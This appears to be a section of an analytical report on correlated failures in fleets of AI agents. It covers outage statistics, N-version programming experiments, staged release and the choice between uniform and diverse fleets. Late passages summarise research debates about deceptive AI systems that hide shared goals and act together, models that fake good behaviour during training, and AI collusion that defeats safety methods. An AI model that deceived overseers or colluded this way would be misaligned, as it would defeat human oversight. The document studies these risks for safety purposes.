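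Outages that begin minutes apart are better evidence of a shared cause than outages in the same week. If Grok and Claude each had 30 serious outages a year at random times, only about one Grok outage in 900 would begin within ten minutes of a Claude outage, as one did in September. However, outages are probably more common in busy hours. If they all fell within the same 50 hours of each week, the figure would be about one in 260.

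OpenAI's trouble started 73 minutes after Grok's. On the same assumptions, a gap that short would occur by chance about once in 120 Grok outages, or once in 36 with the busy hours included. A similar overlap occurred on a Tuesday in June 2024, when ChatGPT failed at about 7:33 a.m. Pacific time while Claude and the search service Perplexity were also having problems, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Both overlaps occurred in the morning during US working hours, when heavy traffic could strain all the companies at once even if they shared no equipment.

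In an operator's own logs, five failures in one day are weak evidence of a common cause, because the example fleet will occasionally have that many even if its copies fail independently. The evidence is much stronger if all five copies were using the same connector and few of the others were. The operator can then replay the failed tasks with only that connector replaced and see whether the failures disappear.

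## Spreading the risk with diverse models and staged release

An operator can run a fleet on several models, so that a flaw in one set of weights affects only some of the copies. This helps only if the models fail for different reasons. The operator can also use staged release, giving a new version to a small part of the fleet first and widening its use in steps, which helps only if a fault appears while few copies have the new version.

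### Splitting the fleet between five models

In the common-cause fleet described earlier, a trigger makes all 10,000 copies fail on 1 day in 10,000. Suppose the operator divides the copies equally among five models, and each model has its own trigger with the same daily chance.

| | One model | Five models with separate triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that fail together | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Average wait for a mass failure | 27 years | 5.5 years |
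| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 100 | 45 |
| Chance of a mass failure within ten years | 31% | 84% |
| Chance that every copy fails on a given day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^20 |

Mass failures happen five times as often but are a fifth as large, so the average number of failed copies stays the same. This is an improvement when harm grows faster than the number of copies that fail together. With the repair team described earlier, customers wait a total of 2.5 million days after all 10,000 copies fail at once, but about 500,000 days after five separate failures of 2,000 copies. The operator also sees its first mass failure sooner, and the other 8,000 copies can keep working.

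Using five models instead of one makes mass failures smaller but more frequent, which is worse if a fifth of the fleet is enough to do the worst damage. The operator with $5 million in reserve, who owes $3,000 for each failure, would owe $6 million after 2,000 failures. It would go bankrupt about every five and a half years with five models, instead of every 27 with one. With ten models, a mass failure would cost $3 million and happen every 2.7 years, which the operator could survive if it rebuilt its reserve in between.

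The table assumes that the five models are equally reliable. If a fleet running only the operator's first choice averages one failure a day, and a fleet running any of the other four averages two, the mixed fleet averages 1.8 failures a day. The table also assumes that no trigger affects more than one model. If a tenth of the triggers affect every model, the whole fleet still fails about once in 274 years, however many models the operator adds.

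The measurements on exam-style questions described earlier show that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Software engineers had a similar problem long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate programmers write the same program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the method should be very reliable, because two or more would rarely be wrong at the same time.

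In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. They compared its 241 outputs on each test with those of a trusted reference program and counted any difference as a failure.

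Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Similar schooling doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, because all the common faults the researchers examined turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson also doubted that the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment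 had exposed its ambiguities.

They suggested instead that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also hypothesized that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, agents built on different models may also be left with the same weaknesses after passing the same acceptance test.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students objected that more disciplined programming would have given a better result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by methods close to their critics' own, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They added that different faults can cause joint failures. In their experiment, many of the faults that did so looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs,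 but the same inputs triggered them. Two models could likewise fail on the same strange file for different reasons.

Voting still removed most of the failures in the experiment. According to the reply, the average program failed on 0.0007 of the tests and the average three-program vote on 0.00004, about 17 times fewer. Had the programs failed independently at their individual rates, the average vote would have failed on about 0.000001 of the tests, dozens of times fewer than it did.

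Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. An operator testing five models for a shared trigger that appears once in decades has the same difficulty.

### Language models in place of the students

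Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They made 69 attempts with different combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

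A majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have averaged less than one. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other programs averaged 173 failures each, so a vote was only moderately better than a typical program. The experiment used only one specification, which has been public for decades, so solutions to it may have been in the models' training data.

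Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more ground. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, and then simulated votes among the rest. They measured how much of the possible gain each vote achieved:

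The share of gain is how much more reliable the vote is than its members are on average, divided by how much more reliable it would be if their failures were independent.

A program counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. The average program did so 88 percent of the time, and a five-way vote did so 91 percent of the time. This increase was 44 percent of the gain possible with independent failures, which implies that independence would have brought the vote to roughly 95 percent. Three-way votes achieved 43 percent of the possible gain, so adding two more programs barely helped.

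The next table shows what happened when the five programs in a vote had something in common.

| What the five programs share or vary | Share of possible gain if all the same | Share of possible gain if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt barely helped. Some mixtures were much better than others. Five-way votes between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69 percent of the possible gain. An operator choosing a second model would do better to measure how much its failures overlap with the first model's than to simply pick a different brand.

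Even so, no mixture beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was right on 98 percent of its problems, while the best pair reached 97 percent. An operator who cares only about average accuracy would use the best model everywhere, so the case for mixing depends on whether it makes the worst failures less severe.

On ordinary tests, 66 percent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed, 72 percent did. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different-looking failures often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of the same faulty shortcut. An operator who compares only the failure logs of two models could therefore overestimate how different the models are.

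The independence baseline assumes every test in a problem is equally difficult, so some of the measured correlation just reflects shared difficulty. The separate analysis of extreme inputs only partly resolves the dispute over baselines described earlier. The study also left out the largest models and used contest problems, which have a single correct answer, unlike much office work.

Models from different companies can still share a great deal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two models may have in common, including training text, a parent model and the software around them, and notes that buying from another vendor removes only some of these links. To measure how independent a checking model is from the agent it checks, Ghanem proposes dividing its miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes that someone else planted. A checker that misses 30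 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second scores 3, while an independent checker would score 1. Conventional software can be a more independent checker for the faults it covers. A fixed rule that refuses payments above $500 has none of a language model's blind spots, but it would not stop a $400 payment to the wrong person.

### Training models to fail apart

A developer could also try to produce several models that make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this is possible with a single set of training data. The paper is mathematical, covers models that answer yes or no, and includes no experiments on language models.

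Some failures are caused by the training data and others by chance in the training process. Missing data is the harder problem. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a rare type, and a model handles this type correctly only if it has seen an example. A dataset of 5,000 cases has a 0.67 percent chance of containing none, and then every model trained on it fails on the type. If the data is instead split into five sets of 1,000, with one model trained on each, every set has a 36.8 percent chance of containing no example. The chance that all five models fail is still 0.67 percent (0.368^5), but each model by itself is far more likely to fail.

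Only more data reduces that risk. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail on a given input. Cutting γ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take about twice as much data.

Chance in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from, is easier to deal with, because the developer can repeat the training with new random choices. For most datasets, the chance that all k models fail on an input is at most

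(2q + √ρ)^k.

Here q is the chance that one training run produces a model that is wrong on the input, and it must be below one half. The term ρ is an upper limit on how often the answer changes when the developer retrains on fresh data with the same random choices. With q at 5 percent and ρ at 1 percent, five models all fail together at most 0.03 percent of the time for at least 90 percent of datasets. But making ρ small takes a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend training each model on its own portion of data unless the developer needs a small ρ for another reason.

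Training models on separate portions of the data can reduce joint failures. In some settings where the data has no errors, two models trained on separate halves are both wrong less often than one model trained on all the data is wrong. But each of the two is usually weaker, and in a fleet where each copy does its own job, weaker models cause more everyday failures.

Developers often build several products from one pretrained model, which is another reason the products may fail together. Suppose a pretrained model has a 1 percent chance of having a blind spot that later training doesn't fix. If five products are built on it, the chance that they all fail on that kind of input is 1 percent. If each product were built on a separately pretrained model and the blind spots arose independently, the chance would be 1 in 10 billion.

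### Releasing a new version in steps

Staged release limits a different risk, that of a bad update reaching everyone at once. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give the new version to a small share of the copies, with a mix of work that resembles the whole fleet's, and leave the rest on the old version.
2. Watch both groups for a fixed period and compare their failures on the same days.
3. Widen the new version's share in steps, perhaps to 10 percent, then half, then everyone, and watch again after each step.
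4. If the new version does worse, return all copies to the old one, which engineers call a rollback, and repair the damage.

If 1 percent of the example fleet runs the new version for seven days, a defect that appears immediately affects 100 copies instead of 10,000. A defect that needs a rare trigger will probably go unnoticed. If the trigger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each day, the chance that it occurs in those seven days is 1 − 0.9999^7, or about 0.07 percent.

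A larger trial isn't always better. The table shows the chance that a trial reveals each of four kinds of fault. In the last two rows, the trigger arrives on the same day for every copy that has the new version.

| Fault in the new version | 100 copies, 7 days | 1,000 copies, 7 days | 100 copies, 70 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy fails at once | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each copy separately has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each day | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
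| Shared trigger, 1 chance in 30 each day | 21% | 21% | 91% |
| Shared trigger, 1 chance in 10,000 each day | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

As with the clean records discussed earlier, extra copies don't help find a shared trigger. Suppose the operator releases a new version in stages, spending a week each at 1, 10 and 50 percent. A fault whose trigger comes about once a month still has a 49 percent chance of first appearing after the full release.

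Delaying a better version allows failures that it would have prevented. If the new version halves the example fleet's failures, an immediate release prevents 3.5 failures a week. The three-week schedule loses 99 percent of that benefit in the first week, 90 percent in the second and half in the third, which adds up to about eight failures. But if the version has a defect that shows at once, the trial keeps it from 9,900 copies. Even if every failure counts the same, the schedule is worthwhile when the chance of such a defect is above about 1 in 1,200. An urgent security fix is different, because the copies still waiting for it stay open to attack.

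A small trial can mislead, as OpenAI's own account shows. The company tested the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update was flawed because it flattered users, so their approval was a poor way to detect the problem. OpenAI later promised to block releases over testers' doubts even when the user figures look good, and to add an optional early-testing phase. The rollback took about a day, and an agent with a similar fault could keep acting during that time.

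Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 was a kind of accidental trial, affecting roughly 1 percent of requests for more than three weeks, and the company had not fixed it when it spread. A trial on a small share of requests is useful only if someone can tell that those requests are getting worse responses. Some faults also hardly occur at small scale, like the one behind OpenAI's outage of December 2024. There seem to be no public figures for how often developers' trials have caught a fault that would otherwise have reached everyone.

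Staged release also covers only changes the operator controls. If a supplier changes its date format for all customers, all copies receive the new format at once, whichever version they run.

### Rate limits, wording and timing

A rate limit caps how many risky actions agents can take in a given period. It has to apply to the whole fleet, because a limit of one deletion per copy per hour still lets 10,000 copies delete 10,000 records in an hour. If the fleet normally deletes 300 records a day, a daily cap of 1,000 stops a mass failure at a tenth of that hourly total. On a busy day, the cap would block legitimate deletions too, until a person raises it. All copies must also report to one counter, which adds another shared dependency.

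Varying the instructions is easy but unreliable. Different prompts barely helped in the voting experiments, but wording can matter much more for rare bad behaviour. In an earlier example, one rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer to 19 percent. If an operator split the fleet evenly among five wordings, one of them that bad, and every copy received the request, about 380 copies would give a harmful answer. If the operator instead picked one of the five at random for the whole fleet, either about 1,900 copies would do so or none would. The average is the same, so this is the same trade-off as with five models. Each extra wording also needs its own testing.

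Varied timing gives people a chance to intervene. If all 10,000 copies process their invoices at 9 a.m., a bad file format affects every one of them before anyone reacts. If the operator spreads the work evenly over 24 hours and someone stops it after two, about 830 copies fail. Some customers get their invoices up to a day later, and the method doesn't help with an error that nobody notices until the next day.

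## Whether uniform or diverse fleets are easier to make safe

A uniform fleet runs on one model, and a diverse fleet runs on several. Nobody seems to have run comparable fleets of both kinds and counted their serious failures. The choice between them is therefore based mostly on argument, experience with ordinary software, and calculations with invented inputs.

### One model to test and repair

What an operator learns about one copy of a model, including its safe habits, holds for the others. If training has made one copy ask before it deletes records, the other 9,999 in a fleet of 10,000 will usually ask in the same circumstances. A firm with 10,000 human clerks would have to train each of them and then check which ones followed the training.

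Testing effort also goes further in a uniform fleet. If one model passes 3,000 independent test scenarios, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate in such scenarios. If the operator divides the scenarios among five models and each passes its 600, the bound for each is 1 in 200. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of uniformity, because writing a good scenario often takes more work than running it, and the operator could run all 3,000 on every model. But someone would still have to investigate odd results from five models, and repeat the work whenever any of them changes.

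A uniform fleet is easier to repair when its copies fail at different times. Suppose a flaw makes each copy fail about once in 10,000 days, independently of the others, and the operator needs three days to fix it after the first failure. In a uniform fleet of 10,000 copies, the first failure comes within a day or so and about three more follow during the repair, for a total of about four. If the operator instead runs five models on 2,000 copies each, and each model has its own such flaw, every flaw causes about 1.6 failures, so the fleet has about eight failures and needs five separate repairs.

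The advantage disappears if the flaw makes all 10,000 copies fail on the same morning, before anyone can start on a fix.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a way to apply one lesson to every copy. The company can see patterns across many conversations, and it turns some of them into specific guidelines, for example on handling a particular tool. But the constitution also warns that such guidelines are more likely than its broad principles to contain errors or miss unusual cases, and an error in a guideline would reach every copy too. Anthropic wants Claude to depart from a guideline that would require something clearly unsafe. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on judgement that comes from the same weights in every copy.

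### The argument about Microsoft

Computer security specialists debated this question about operating systems more than 20 years ago. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper's publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, but the seven specialists who wrote it said they had reached their conclusions independently.

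The argument for diversity depends on distinguishing it from redundancy. Redundancy, or having spares, protects cheaply against random faults. It does nothing against an attack that can reach all the machines, because the spares have the same vulnerability. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, have spread fast because their spread required little guesswork about what the next machine was running.

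Geer and colleagues also doubted that patching could keep up. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days. Many home users didn't understand them, and operators of critical systems were reluctant to install them because patches regularly created new flaws. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm had been available for six months when the worm struck.

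The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry, and claimed that this limit would remove the monoculture risk. The same limit would only reduce the risk for a fleet of agents. If half of the 10,000 copies failed together, the repair team described earlier would still need 250 days to fix them.

One of the seven later found fault with the argument. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, raised three objections:

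- **Computers with the same software still differ.** They have different firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, which is 1 percent at most.
- **Diversity uses up expertise.** A single operating system secured by experts is much safer than two that less expert staff have set up.
- **Two or three products provide little diversity.** South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of varieties of potato. A network with two kinds of system gains very little of that protection, and an attacker needs a hole in only one of them.

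Schneier still thought monoculture dangerous, but considered it more important to spend the effort on protecting the systems already in use.

His objections carry over to agents unevenly. Copies of an agent differ in their tools, histories and instructions, much as computers differ in their settings. But when a company hosts a model on its own servers, it can replace the weights for every customer at once. This deals with the old problem of patches that nobody installs, and is probably the best reason to expect uniformity to work better for agents than it did for personal computers. It also removes some of the unevenness that helped to contain Storm, since no copies are left on an older version. (Operators who download open models and run them themselves still have the problem of stale versions.)

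The objection that a diverse fleet has more blind spots is strongest when someone is looking for them. An accident, such as a supplier changing its date format, isn't aimed at the weakest model. A diverse fleet still has more blind spots that an accident could hit, though each affects fewer copies.

Some variety is possible within a uniform product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced code scrambling for Windows Vista to make it more resilient to viruses and worms. Such techniques arrange the same program differently on each machine, so an attack that relies on one arrangement fails on the others. The nearest equivalents for agents are varied wording and timing, which an operator can add without buying a second model.

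### How many bad models it takes

Five models may be much safer than one or much more dangerous, depending on how many of them have to be bad before a disaster happens. Let each model have a 5 percent chance of a hidden defect that testing has missed. If one bad model is enough, the chance of a disaster with five independent models is

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6 percent.

If all five must be bad, it is

0.05^5 = 0.0000003, or about 3 in 10 million.

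The uniform fleet has a 5 percent chance either way, because a defect in its one model is in every copy. The last column of the table uses the common-shock model from earlier. Each model still has a 5 percent chance of a defect, but one percentage point of that comes from a defect that all five share.

| Bad models needed for a disaster | Uniform fleet | Five models, independent defects | Five models, some defects shared |
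|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| Two | 5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Three | 5% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Four | 5% | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| Five | 5% | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

The diverse fleet is worse only in the top row. Even there, both fleets have the same number of defective copies on average, 500 out of 10,000, so harm proportional to that number would be equal in expectation. The top row describes harms that a fifth of the fleet, or a single copy, can do in full. For example, if five models can all write to the same customer database, any one of them could delete it.

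The operator partly decides which row applies. If five models work side by side with the same powers, one bad model may be enough to cause harm, whereas a harmful payment that needs approval from all five goes through only if all five wrongly approve it. Requiring all five approvals also blocks more legitimate work. If each model wrongly rejects 1 percent of good payments, independently of the others, the five together reject 4.9 percent.

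Shared defects greatly increase the risk in the lower rows. A 1 percent chance of a defect common to all five models multiplies the bottom figure by about 32,000. In the top row, sharing defects slightly reduces the risk, because overlapping defects leave more cases in which all five models are sound. An operator who can't prevent one bad model from causing a disaster therefore has a reason to prefer models that are alike.

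These figures assume that five models are as well tested as one, contrary to Schneier's point about expertise. When two bad models are needed, the diverse fleet is safer only if each model's chance of a defect is below about 7.6 percent. If splitting the testing budget raised that chance from 5 to 10 percent, the uniform fleet would be safer. When all five must be bad and their defects are independent, the diverse fleet is safer until each model's chance of a defect reaches 55 percent. When one bad model is enough, the threshold is about 1 percent.

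### Do defects give a warning?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a defect will be noticed in time. In debates about more advanced AI, some alignment researchers expect most systems to be closely related, because training is expensive enough that developers will copy methods that have worked, and because they will use each generation of models to help build the next. All the systems would then be about equally safe or unsafe. The safety of the first one would matter a great deal, because its successors would probably inherit its flaws and no safe models would exist to keep the unsafe ones in check.

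These researchers also expect few small warnings before a large failure, because deceptive systems with the same goals could all behave well until they were able to succeed together. Others reply that abilities grow gradually, so people should catch some clumsy early attempts. Supporters of the first view answer with the example of a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The crew keeps quiet until it is strong enough, so the captain may see no small mutiny before the large one, even though nothing about the crew has changed suddenly.

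This argument applies only partly to reckless agents, because they have no reason to keep quiet. In a large uniform fleet, a flaw that makes copies fail at separate times soon becomes visible. But a flaw with a rare shared trigger can stay as well hidden as a plot until the trigger occurs. A diverse fleet has an advantage with such flaws because, as in the earlier comparison, its first mass failure tends to come sooner and affect fewer copies. The operator would learn from that failure how a mass failure unfolds and how fast its staff can react, but not what would trigger mass failures in the other four models.

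Researchers also disagree about how much uniform systems have in common. Companies often fine-tune one general model, which means training it further for particular jobs. Some researchers think fine-tuning mostly directs an existing ability to a task and leaves the model's basic tendencies alone. Others think it can change how safe the model is, so versions trained for different jobs could differ a great deal. Later evidence gives some support to the second view. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in many unrelated areas. An operator who fine-tunes a model separately for invoices and for customer service therefore can't assume that tests of the original cover both versions. The operator loses part of the benefit of uniformity, and the versions may still share the original's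 blind spots.

### Safety training that fails in the same places

The bottom rows of the table apply only to models whose defects are independent, and the exam questions and programming experiments described earlier give little reason to expect independence. Cohen and colleagues note that training could in principle produce models that are equally accurate and make different mistakes, but that standard methods often fail to do this unless someone deliberately aims for it.

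Dung and Mai raise the same problem for the methods developers use to make models safe. They start from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. As with copies that check one another, extra protections add little if they all fail under the same conditions.

They then judged seven safety methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. The table covers four of the methods:

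- **Human feedback** trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** replaces many of the human ratings with those of another model that follows written rules.
- **Debate** has two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds the internal signals linked to concepts such as honesty and strengthens or weakens them.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
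|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay for costly safety measures | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
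| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Using both kinds of feedback leaves five conditions that neither method handles, while combining debate and representation engineering leaves only one. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on the second combination, although it is an open question whether debate works in practice.

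For agents that are merely careless, the last row matters most, and all four methods may fail there. A new file format or a broken tool is the kind of new situation in which training might stop working. Only one of the seven methods avoids this condition. It would build a system that explains and answers questions without acting, so the system might be able to check an agent but couldn't replace one.

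These are the judgements of two researchers, who call them exploratory and uncertain, and nobody has measured how often the methods fail together. The judgements are also not always consistent. The paper places one of the other methods, in which people break a task into simpler parts for AI systems to learn from, among those with the fewest weaknesses, but elsewhere it says that systems trained this way may be prone to deception and collusion.

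Still, the table suggests that models bought from five companies could all have the same weakness if the companies all relied on human and AI feedback. Different kinds of protection for one model, such as representation engineering, a fixed payment limit and a person who approves large transfers, might share fewer gaps than those five models would.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were much more alike than people's to begin with, even when the models had nothing to gain from agreeing. Models that start out different may also become more alike in use. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents working together developed correlated errors and converging preferences, and the remedies it tested did not remove the risk. An operator who mixes models for safety may therefore need to limit how much the models read of each other's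 work, which gives up some of the benefit of cooperation.

### Advice to operators and regulators

Some recent proposals would design diversity into systems. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of AI and cryptography, suggests building it into markets where AI agents trade, because agents seem to vary less than people do. It presents this as a research question, and some of its evidence is anecdotal. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that safety training is partly a deliberate attempt to make models uniform, since variety in whether a model produces toxic text is undesirable. The same training can also remove useful variety.

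A fleet can combine uniformity and diversity if the operator decides where each belongs. Every copy can follow the same rule against deleting records without permission, while the system that enforces the rule works differently from the copies. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer drawing on the report by Reid and colleagues, similarly advises regulators and managers to check agents with different methods, including people and fixed rules, and to treat unanimity in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign. It acknowledges that diversity may reduce consistency or efficiency.

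No regulator appears to have adopted anything like the 50 percent cap for AI agents. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* proposes the milder step of requiring safety reports to include measurements of diversity, with stronger requirements where the stakes are high. The effect of any such rule would depend heavily on what it counted. For example, an operator could satisfy a cap based on brand names by splitting its fleet equally between two companies' models, even if both had learned from the same teacher model and ran in the same data centre.
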